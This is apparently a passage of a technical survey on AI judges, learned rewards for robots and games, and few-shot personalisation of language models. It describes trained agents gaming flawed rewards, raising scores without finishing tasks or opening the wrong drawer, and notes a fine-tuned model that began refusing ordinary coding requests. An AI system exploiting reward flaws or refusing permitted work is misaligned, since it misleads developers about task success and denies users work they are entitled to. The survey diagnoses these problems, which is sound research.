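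In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. These judges assigned categories such as "contradiction", but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the same problem for preference pairs, where ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

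Adding more judges doesn't solve this, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand judges count as fewer than five independent ones. Using different models helps only partly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and the average across different models was still 0.24.

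Feng and colleagues found that panels could improve consistency by up to 15%, but a panel can become more consistent without agreeing more with people.

Human labels make a panel of judges more useful by showing how far to trust each one. The rule behind *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) weights each vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy on labelled pairs. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85. The second judge is just as informative as the first, because reversing its votes makes them right 70% of the time.

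On four benchmarks, Li obtained better probabilities by keeping all the judges than by keeping the five most accurate, but this required a further correction fitted to the labels. Without that correction, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy. Li used half of each benchmark for fitting, between 175 and about 1,500 labelled pairs. The simple weights also assume that the judges' errors are independent, so a small human sample may not be enough to correct a panel whose judges share many mistakes.

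### Correcting a win rate

It takes less information to correct an average than to correct individual labels. Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 10,000 pairs and gives X a win rate of 62%. People label a random 300 of these pairs. On the 300, the judge gives X 61% and people give it 54%, so the judge appears to overstate X by 7 points. The corrected win rate is

62% + (54% − 61%) = 55%

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. With a random sample, the corrected figure is right on average even if the judge is badly biased. Its precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. On each of the 300 pairs, the difference between the human label and the judge's is −1, 0 or 1. If they disagree on a share D of the pairs, the standard error is approximately

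√( (D − 0.07²) / 300 + (0.62 × 0.38) / 10,000 )

When D is 25%, this comes to 2.9 points. The 300 human labels alone would give 54% with a standard error of √(0.54 × 0.46 / 300), which is also 2.9 points, so the judge's 10,000 labels add no precision. When D is 10%, the standard error falls to between 1.8 and 1.9 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 730 of them. The 95% interval then runs from 51% to 59% instead of 49% to 61%, and because it excludes 50%, we can conclude that people prefer X.

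Judges rarely agree that closely with individual people on open-ended responses. Even with the best prompts, Lee and colleagues' judge disagreed with annotators on 22–31% of pairs, depending on the task. At those rates, the full correction saves few human labels or does worse than using the human labels alone.

Giving the judge partial weight does somewhat better. With half weight, the estimate becomes

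54% + 0.5 × (62% − 61%) = 54.5%

At 25% disagreement, the standard error is then 2.5 points, about what it would be with nearly 100 more human labels. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's choices match people's, which the developer can estimate from the same 300 pairs.

### Spreading a few labels over many pairs

A corrected win rate is no help in training a policy, because it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Cao and colleagues correct the labels by separating what a judge notices from how much each quality counts. They asked 21 judges to compare responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they usually agreed about the individual qualities, on 86% of comparisons once the researchers had excluded two judges with severe position bias. The method keeps these narrower verdicts and uses labels from the target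 dataset to learn new weights:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

Each d records which response has more of a quality, each w is that quality's weight, and b is a constant. With 256 labels from each dataset, agreement with the reference labels rose by 1.7 to 4.1 points for the four judges tested. With only 32 labels, two judges improved and two became slightly worse. The method requires 174 calls to the judge per pair, one for each of 87 qualities in each of two orders. Some of the reference labels came from AI systems or benchmark criteria, so the gains don't only measure agreement with people.

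A cheaper method labels pairs using a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, instead of asking a model for verdicts. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026), people first label up to 500 pairs. The researchers run the model on each response with its prompt and record the activations at the last token from layers just past the middle. They then fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers that estimates the probability that people chose a response. The probe scores both responses in up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers train the policy on these labels.

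On Anthropic's dialogue data, the probe matched held-out human labels on 58–62% of pairs, close to the reported 63% agreement between annotators. On the other two datasets, it matched 75–80% and 60–63%. The smallest models did no better than chance when prompted for a verdict, so their activations contained information missing from their answers. Larger models often judged pairs well without a probe, and Qwen3-14B's verdicts matched 90% of the labels on the easiest dataset.

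The results depend heavily on the training method. DPO normally trains on hard labels, so a wrong label keeps pushing the policy in the wrong direction. A variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target of half a point for the gap in implicit reward and penalises the squared distance from it. A half-point gap corresponds to a 62% preference in the Bradley–Terry formula, which suits a probe that is right about 60% of the time.

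With DPO, using the probe to extend 500 labels to more examples produced a better policy than training directly on the same 500 for four of five models. Direct training needed between 1,000 and 2,500 labels to catch up. The researchers also compared the probe's labels with 50,000 original labels and with random ones, using five models and three datasets. The table counts the settings in which the policy trained on the probe's labels won more comparisons than it lost, as judged by a language model.

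| Probe labels compared with | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 original labels | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Random labels | 13 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

The DPO results make sense, since the probe's labels were usually better than random ones and always worse than the full set. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude from the IPO results that IPO tolerates noisy labels. But random labels usually produced a better policy than the probe's labels under IPO, which is hard to explain if the policy was learning what people prefer. IPO training with these settings may have damaged the models, and random labels may have done less harm because they pushed the models in no consistent direction.

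A small human check did not settle whether the original labels or the probe's labels produce better policies. Four people judged 250 pairs from two models trained with DPO and one trained with IPO. Under DPO, they confirmed that the full set of original labels produced better policies. Under IPO, they preferred the policy trained on the probe's labels by 76% to 19%, whereas the automatic evaluator had favoured the one trained on the original labels by 45% to 34%.

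Label smoothing, which turns each hard label into a soft one, makes DPO less sensitive to wrong labels. For the smallest model, treating labels as 60% certain cut the share of comparisons lost to the original labels from 63% to 33%. Most of the drop came from additional ties, since wins rose only from 17% to 25%.

The probe needs more labels than most few-shot methods. It improves little with fewer than 100 and gains the most between 250 and 500. The 50,000 new labels contain no more information about people than the 500 human labels used to fit the probe, and any bias in the probe affects all the new labels. A developer should therefore hold out some human labels to test the result.

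The choice of model also matters. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped the PRISM data by age and location and found that a pretrained model's activations separated chosen responses from rejected ones. This separation was much weaker or absent in versions that had gone through standard preference training. Such training may remove information about groups whose preferences differ from those in the training data.

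In one test, the probe was fitted to 500 labels from people in Africa aged 18 to 24. In six of eight settings, the resulting policy wrote text closer to the responses this group had preferred than a policy trained directly on all the group's labels did. The comparison used an automatic measure of text similarity, and nobody from the group judged the new responses.

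## Rewards for games and robots from a description or a few choices

Models can also supply the rewards used to train agents that negotiate, play games or control robots. An agent learns to repeat whatever scored well in its episodes (complete attempts at the task). A reward for "negotiate stubbornly" or "jump like a person" is hard to write by hand, and training can take thousands of episodes, too many for a person to score. Researchers have therefore had a language model score a transcript of each episode, a vision-language model (which takes images as well as text) score images of it, or a language model write a program that computes the reward.

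### Judging a transcript

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 whether an agent's episodes met a user's wish. The prompt describes the task, gives the wish, reports what happened and ends with that question. A short program converts "Yes" to a reward of 1 and "No" to 0. The user states the wish once, before training, either in words or through a few example episodes marked yes or no.

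One test used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. The agent had to learn a rule not stated in the prompt, such as rejecting any offer below 30%. A small neural network trained on the same data did about as well as GPT-3 when both had ten examples. GPT-3 stayed accurate with a single example and a short explanation, but the network, which could use only the example, did not. Removing the explanation lowered GPT-3's accuracy by 32% on average.

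In a harder game, DealOrNoDeal, two agents divide books, hats and balls that they value differently. The researchers gave GPT-3 three example negotiations for each style, with a short reason for each verdict. GPT-3's rewards were right 90% of the time, against 50% for a network trained on the same three examples. That network needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3. Agents trained with GPT-3's rewards negotiated in the requested style 80% of the time, close to the 84% for agents trained with the true reward.

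For the "versatile" style, which meant never repeating a proposal, the network answered "no" 96% of the time. Its labels were still about as accurate as GPT-3's because most episodes were not versatile. But the agent learned much less from them, since a reward that is nearly always 0 gives an agent little behavior to repeat. Developers can detect this problem by measuring accuracy separately on good and bad episodes.

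For well-known goals, the researchers gave no examples. They listed the four outcomes of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and asked GPT-3 which ones met a goal. The agents always reached a correct outcome when the goal was the greatest total reward or equal rewards, and 75% of the time for two more technical goals. One of these was Rawlsian fairness, which means making the worst-off player's reward as large as possible. GPT-3 got part of the definition wrong, describing it as what a player can get against an opponent who maximises their own reward. The mistake was visible only because the prompt asked for a definition first, which is an easy precaution to take with any zero-shot reward.

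A correct definition can still omit part of what the user wants. Someone who asks for a stubborn negotiator probably still wants a deal, but "stubborn" was defined as repeating the same proposal, and in one negotiation the agent did so until the talks collapsed and both sides got nothing.

In a pilot study, ten people each chose a negotiating style and labelled three negotiations. They rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 for matching their chosen style, against 1.6 for agents trained on reversed labels. The difference shows that the reward responded to the examples, but agents trained on reversed labels are a weak baseline.

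### Scoring images against a sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot from single sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They used CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors (lists of numbers) and gives matching pairs vectors that point in similar directions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

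reward = (text · image) / (‖text‖ × ‖image‖)

An image's vector also reflects things unrelated to the task, such as the background. The researchers corrected for this with a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot". They drew a line through the vectors for the baseline and the goal, and moved the image's vector towards that line:

reward = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²

Here s and g are the vectors for the image and the goal, both scaled to length 1, and p is the point on the line nearest to s. When α is 0, the formula reduces to the cosine, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2(s · g). When α is 1, the formula depends only on the image's position along the line. On the kneeling task, the correction brought the reward closer to human labels and helped small models most.

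Even without the correction, the robot learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits, succeeding in all 100 test episodes for each. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the researchers judged the episodes, counting each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. Crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, which probably explains that failure. Standing on one leg may be impossible for a simulated robot with round feet, in which case a better reward would not have helped.

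The robot learned to kneel only when the largest of four CLIP models provided the reward. With the other three, the success rate was 0%, although the models' agreement with human labels improved steadily with size. Replacing the simulator's original graphics with more realistic textures raised the success rate from 36% to 91%, and also using a better camera angle raised it to 100%. Developers should look at the exact images that the model receives, since a pose that is obvious in the simulator may be unclear in them.

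Newer systems score whole videos. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested how well 22 models rate progress from 1 to 5 in 2,831 episodes from real robots. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google built for robotics, had an error of 0.91. RoboReward 8B needs no labels for a new task, but it was trained on about 45,000 scored episodes of other tasks. Most available recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Training a smaller version without these failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45.

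They then trained a real robot arm on two new tasks, using rewards from different sources. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With so few trials, RoboReward's shortfall against the person could be chance. Its lead over Gemini probably isn't.

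False successes are a common problem with these models. In a nut-assembly task from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a zero-shot model often gave a reward before the robot had finished. The agent's score rose throughout training, yet it never completed the task. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a lightly fine-tuned model also output "yes" too often. Accepting an episode only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false successes on 40 hand-labelled episodes. A stricter threshold can also reject real successes, so a developer needs to count both kinds of error. *TOPReward* (2026) also uses a model's probabilities, in this case to estimate progress, and needs no training on robot tasks.

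### Reward code revised by human choices

A language model can instead write a program that calculates the reward from quantities such as a robot's height and speed. In-context preference learning (ICPL) (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses a person's choices to improve that program. GPT-4 first writes six reward functions from a description of the task and the simulator's code. The system trains an agent on each, and a person watches videos of the six agents and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the reward functions for those two agents, a record of how the functions' components behaved in training, and a summary of how earlier winners differed. It uses these to write six new functions.

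After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners, which makes 11 choices in all. Finding the best of six videos takes five pairwise comparisons and finding the worst of the rest takes four, so the researchers count the total as 5 × (5 + 4) + 4 = 49 comparisons.

The researchers tested the method with simulated people, who always chose according to a hidden task score, and then with volunteers. The table shows four of the five tasks that both groups judged; higher scores are better. The column for older methods, which learn a reward model from scratch, gives the best of the three.

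| Task | Older methods, 15,000 comparisons | GPT-4's code, no feedback | Revised by simulated choices | Revised by volunteers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Humanoid running | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Shadow robot hand | 0.3 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.3 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 24.1 |

Most of the advantage over the older methods appeared before anyone made any choices, so it comes from GPT-4's existing ability to write rewards. Volunteers' choices clearly helped on two of the four tasks and made almost no difference on the other two. The scores are also the best from repeated runs, and scores varied widely between runs.

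Human choices matter more when nobody can write down the goal. The researchers asked for a humanoid that jumps like a real person, and the most common result lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. This gets the robot off the ground, so a simple measure of jumping would have rewarded it. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. Later versions bent both legs and lowered the upper body before jumping. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the resulting jump to the best one produced without feedback, though this compares only one selected result from each method.

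The person must be able to judge the task from a video. Yu and colleagues left a robot dog out of the volunteer trials because viewers could not tell whether it was following its commands. Each round also required several hours of training before the person could choose again.

Later systems let models make some of the choices. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which trains agents for a racing game, discards reward functions that disagree with stored preferences. A vision-language model then compares the agents trained with the remaining functions in pairs, and a person comments only on the best one. *PROF* (2025) ranks and revises its reward code automatically. In *VIRAL*, Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic and colleagues (2025) revise reward functions using either a person's feedback or a video model's description of the agent, and report faster learning in five simulated environments.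 This automation saves people time, but a model that judges jumps by whether the feet leave the ground would choose the leg-lift jump.

*CLIFT* (2026), which adapts a Google robotics model to humanoid robots, uses human choices to select reward scores rather than reward code. A vision-language model proposes several sequences of step-by-step rewards for each episode, and the system picks one sequence per episode so that the totals agree with as many human comparisons as possible. Suppose a person prefers episode A to B, and the proposed totals are 40 or 70 for A and 55 or 60 for B. The system must choose 70 for A, but either total for B fits. With few comparisons and many proposals, some selection will usually fit by luck, so developers need to check the selection against held-out comparisons here too. The system then trains a reusable reward model on the chosen sequences.

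### What to watch before trusting the reward

Developers usually trust a reward if it separates successes from failures and the agent's success rate rises in training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack* that a reward can pass both tests while teaching a robot to act on the wrong object. They told a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers and trained it with Robometer, a model that scores videos. Success rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%. When the reward came from the simulator's check of whether the task was complete, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Training with RoboReward 8B caused the same problem as training with Robometer. On a physical arm, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from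 8% to 24%.

Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. The remaining failures, which made up 69% of attempts, must therefore have averaged about 0.18. The formula for training with a penalty multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(reward / β). If every attempt had its group's average score and β were 0.5, the multipliers would be 3.60 for successes, 3.39 for wrong-drawer failures and 1.44 for the rest. After rescaling, successes would rise to 29% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%, close to what happened. Wrong-drawer failures grow along with successes, despite scoring slightly lower, because both score far above the attempts that achieve little.

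Robometer's overall accuracy did not show this. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer attempts were only 17% of the failures, and accuracy on the other failures was 91%, so the average stayed high (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85). Overall accuracy is still useful for choosing between reward models. In simulation, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and the trained agent's performance.

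A person can look for the problem before training by watching the starting agent's attempts and sorting them into successes, attempts that do the right thing to the wrong object, and other failures. If the wrong-object attempts score above the average of the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. This check needed 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its prediction was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. The same comparison should work for other near misses, such as the leg-lift jump, if someone notices them in the videos.

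The person should also reword the instruction and score the same video again, because the wording can change the score. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) show a video that scored 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". They tested 2,390 robot episodes with several wordings each. When the rewording changed an action into a description of the result, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 gave the same video both failing and passing scores in 30% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16% and RoboReward 8B in 11%. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Among models with similar average errors, those that gave contradictory scores more often also picked worse episodes when choosing the best of several.

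If the check finds a problem, training more gently only slows the problem down. Luo and colleagues fixed the drawer reward by returning every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position in the simulator, then scoring the new images. Wrong-drawer failures then stayed close to their starting rate, and success rose by 14 points. The fix needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back. Training can also produce behaviour that the starting agent never showed, so someone has to keep watching high-scoring episodes throughout.

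## Inferring one person's preferences from a few examples

A system that adapts to one person usually has little evidence about them, and each kind of evidence leaves some of their preferences uncertain. The system might have a few choices between responses, some emails they wrote, their edits to a draft, past conversations, or facts such as their age and country.

| Evidence | What it records | What it leaves open |
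|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected responses | Which of two responses the person preferred | Which difference between them mattered |
| Writing samples | How the person writes for one purpose | Whether they want to read the same style |
| Edits to a draft | What they changed and what they left alone | Whether they were fixing an error or changing the style |
| Past conversations | Complaints and follow-up requests | Whether a request applied only to that task |
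| Demographic facts | Which groups the person belongs to | Whether they share those groups' typical preferences |

Developers can use a few examples from one person without data from many other users. They can copy the examples into the prompt, retrieve only the parts relevant to the current request, or have a language model turn them into a user profile or a list of principles. With writing samples, developers can also fine-tune a model for that person.

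### Why a few choices are ambiguous

Suppose a user twice chooses a response that is both shorter and more informal than the alternative. Three hypotheses are equally likely at the start: the user wants brevity, informality or examples. Under each hypothesis, the user chooses the response that better fits that preference with probability 0.8, or chooses either one with probability 0.5 if both fit equally well.

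Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. After two choices, the brevity and informality hypotheses each have a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the examples hypothesis has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.53 gives the middle column below. The last column shows the probabilities after the user also chooses a short formal response over a long informal one.

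| The user wants | At the start | After two choices | After the third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Informality | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Examples | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

More choices like the first two would make examples a less likely explanation, but brevity and informality would remain equally likely, each approaching a probability of 0.5. The third choice separates brevity from informality because they predict different answers, so a system that can choose its comparisons should look for pairs like this one.

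The user might also have picked a response because it was better written, which reveals nothing about their personal taste. To address this, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, had a language model write four versions of each fact-checking explanation, then choose between them as readers with different profiles would. Some of their training uses only pairs where two readers prefer different versions and both choices stay the same when the versions are shown in reverse order, because general quality can't explain both choices. However, the readers were simulated, so the pairs may reflect the model's assumptions about how such readers differ.

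### Putting examples in the prompt

The simplest method is to show a model some of the person's earlier choices and ask what they would choose next. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 32 trained annotators, who compared responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task and could prefer either response or stay neutral. The researchers gave the model between one and eight examples drawn from 40 of these judgements and used it to predict the other 60.

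Some prompts also included the annotator's reasons, which they had given aloud while watching a replay of their session. Others included a log of how the annotator had used the interface, including what they looked at and for how long. The table shows how often the prediction was right, averaged over four models and four different numbers of examples. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

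| What the prompt contains | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the annotator | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choices and interface log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Choices and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Choices, reasons and interface log | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Reasons probably help because they make a choice less ambiguous. A user who says "I liked that it was short" shows that brevity mattered rather than informality, without needing a third comparison. But reasons took about five times as long to collect per item as the logs. The logs usually lowered accuracy, perhaps because a long pause can mean interest, confusion or an interruption.

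The researchers recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight choices and reasons, which raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. They picked this setting from 64 combinations after seeing the results, so part of the gain may be luck. On average, accuracy rose with up to four examples and then barely changed.

The examples contained information about the individual, because replacing them with another annotator's examples lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. Yet the method did not clearly beat always guessing the annotator's most frequent answer. It did 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. On the pairs where an annotator disagreed with the majority, it was right 36–37% of the time, only slightly better than random guessing. Developers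 should therefore compare any few-shot predictor with the person's most frequent answer, which can be calculated without a language model.

Annotators who often stayed neutral were much harder to predict on helpfulness. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, those who were often neutral on one were usually often neutral on the other (a correlation of 0.73). Their predictability was much less consistent across the two tasks (a correlation of 0.18). He et al. did not ask annotators to judge the same pairs again, so it is unknown how much the annotators' own inconsistency limits prediction accuracy.

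### Choosing what to retrieve

A person's long history can contain more evidence of their preferences than a prompt should include. *FleetPilot* (2026) treats this history as a set of observations that only partly specify what the person wants, and whose relevance changes over time and with the request. For example, a preference for informal emails may be irrelevant to a question about tax.

Many systems retrieve the records most similar to the current request, but a similar record may add nothing new. *Less Is Personal* (2026) instead scores a record by how much it improves the response over using no history and over using similar records from other users. The second comparison matters because a well-written email can improve the next one even if someone else wrote it. The method also penalizes extra text and aims to stop adding records when more would repeat, contradict or dilute those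 already selected. It can select no records if a request needs none.

Past conversations can also change the model's behavior without taking up space in the prompt. *UPSHIFT* (2026) compares the model's internal activations for its first response in a session with those for its response after the user's feedback. It averages the differences over the user's sessions and adds this average to the model's activations when the user asks something new. Averaging should largely remove one-off requests, such as more detail on one recipe, and keep those that recur in most sessions. The method needs no training, but users would find an average of activations hard to read or correct.

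### Learning from edits

People who use a writing assistant often edit its drafts before sending them, so edits require no extra work. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) introduced a framework called PRELUDE, in which a system infers a written description of the user's preferences from their edits. CIPHER is their algorithm for doing this. For each new document, it works as follows:

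1. It finds the most similar earlier documents and retrieves the description stored with each.
2. A language model combines these into one description, such as "concise, with bullet points".
3. The model writes a draft with this description in its prompt, and the user edits the draft.
4. If the user changed very little, CIPHER stores the description it used. Otherwise, it asks the model what preference would explain the edits and stores the answer.

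The researchers tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, with 200 documents for each. GPT-4 simulated the user, with a different hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a playful story for news articles. The table gives the total number of tokens that the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
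|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated as edits arrive | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, combining five descriptions | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third on summaries and two thirds on emails. With a different measure of document similarity, it reduced editing on emails by 73%. On summaries, using a single description for all documents did worse than no learning, probably because it pushed the model towards one style when the user wanted five. CIPHER also used far less text than the method that put past edits in the prompt.

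Its descriptions were often wrong, though. On summaries, they were closest to the correct preference in 48% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing, and the simulated user still made about five times as many edits as when the model had the true preference.

This test suited the method because each hidden preference fitted in one line and depended only on the type of document, which retrieval by similarity can often detect. There were also two small tests with people. In the first, seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73% of the pairs a majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one written from past edits. In the second, three other people edited drafts to match a preference the researchers had assigned, rather than their own, and made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's drafts as to drafts written from the assigned preference itself.

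Real edits would also be harder to interpret. CIPHER treats a nearly unedited draft as a sign that its description was right, but a user in a hurry may send a draft they don't much like. And when a user corrects a date, the model could infer a stylistic preference the user doesn't have.

### Learning from writing samples

If someone has written a few emails of the kind they want, a developer can fine-tune a model on them, but ordinary fine-tuning easily overfits on so few samples. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that turns fewer than ten samples into many preference labels.

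DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on the person's samples. The model then attempts the same tasks, and DITTO treats each sample as preferred to the model's attempts. Four emails with ten attempts each give 40 comparisons, and nobody has to label them. After training on these comparisons with DPO, the model makes new attempts and the process repeats. In 70% of the comparisons, a sample is paired with one of the latest attempts, and in 20% with an older one. The remaining 10% treat a later attempt as preferred to an earlier one, on the assumption that the model is improving.

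In one study, 16 participants each wrote two emails for each of two tasks, often by editing a draft from GPT-4. They then compared emails for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. DITTO trained a small model, Mistral 7B, while the prompting methods used GPT-4.

| Method | Win rate against the other methods |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the four emails | 55.5% |
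| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt written by the participant | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

Each win rate comes from 128 comparisons, so its standard error is about 4 points. Many participants were doctoral students who had experience with prompting, yet their own instructions did slightly worse than giving GPT-4 their emails. GPT-4's emails contained more stock phrases, such as "hope this message finds you well", which may have lost them votes. Newer models may copy a style from examples more faithfully, so DITTO's lead over prompting could be smaller today.

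Writing samples may also be more efficient than choices between pairs. One of the researchers wrote four emails and labelled 500 pairs generated by the model before it was trained on them. Training on the 500 labels did not match DITTO with the four emails. If none of the model's emails sound like the person, choosing the better of two reveals little about how the person writes. Even when the pairs came from a model fine-tuned on the four emails, matching DITTO took more than 500 labels. The result comes from a single person who already had ideal emails in mind, so the ratio of labels to writing samples may be very different for other people and tasks.

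Repeating the process too often made the results worse, probably because the model overfitted. The model also lost other skills and often refused to write code. The researchers solved this by storing the training in an adapter, a small add-on to the model, and switching it off for unrelated requests. The samples only show what the person wants when the assistant writes on their behalf. Someone who writes two-line emails may still want a detailed explanation of a medical result.

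### From choices to written principles

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse the method Bai and colleagues used to label responses from a constitution. They start with the labels and look for a short list of principles that would reproduce them. A language model reads each pair of responses and proposes several principles that could explain why one was preferred, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm then groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.

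It then tests each principle on every pair. The model classifies the principle as favouring the first response, favouring the second or irrelevant. The algorithm discards principles that don't help to reproduce the labels and those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of labels they predict correctly minus the number they get wrong, and the highest-ranked principles become the constitution. Testing and filtering mattered most, and performance fell on every dataset without them.

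Written principles can override a model's default preferences. In one experiment, researchers took 65 pairs that people had labelled and reversed every label. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels on new pairs when it had no constitution, and with 66% when it used constitutions (lists of written principles) inferred from the 65 reversed pairs. GPT-3.5 stayed close to 50% with the same constitutions.

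The evidence for individuals is much weaker. The researchers inferred three principles for each of two people, who had labelled 9 and 12 pairs. Each person's principles helped to reproduce their own labels but not the other's. However, the researchers chose these two people because their preferences differed, and there were too few labels to test the principles on new pairs. A principle unrelated to a person's taste would still match at least seven of nine labels 9% of the time, so if the model proposed 50 such principles, four or five would match that many by chance.

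A principle that predicts a person's choices well may not be the reason for them. Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions can fit the same labels equally well, as with the tie between brevity and informality. On Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), a principle favouring "overly lengthy" responses matched 57% of the choices it applied to. Few voters would say they want overly lengthy responses, but they may have wanted more information and accepted the length.

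### Testing a persona before using it

Holding back some of the person's choices helps to detect principles that fit by luck. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, do this with the 5 to 15 labels that a user typically provides. The method has three steps:

1. A language model guesses which response the user chose in each training pair and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this on ten random subsets and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the held-back choices.
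2. The model turns these explanations into a short user profile, which the researchers call a persona.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method tries ten sets of the user's past choices as examples, and again keeps the set that best predicts the held-back choices.

The final prompt contains the persona and the examples. The researchers tested this prompt on users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM, keeping only pairs on which several judge models disagreed. The table shows how often the judge predicted the user's choice, for each of two sizes of Llama model. The margins of error are about 4 points for Arena and 1.2 for PRISM.

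| What the prompt contains about the user | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographic facts | – | – | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| List of facts from past conversations | 58.1% | 57.6% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Persona | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

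With the larger model, all the gain came from the examples, and the persona alone did no better than no information about the user. The smaller model did better when it wrote personas using instructions that the researchers had optimised on the larger one, reaching 61.6% on Arena and 55.2% on PRISM with both persona and examples. A persona may help a model that can't infer the pattern from the user's choices on its own.

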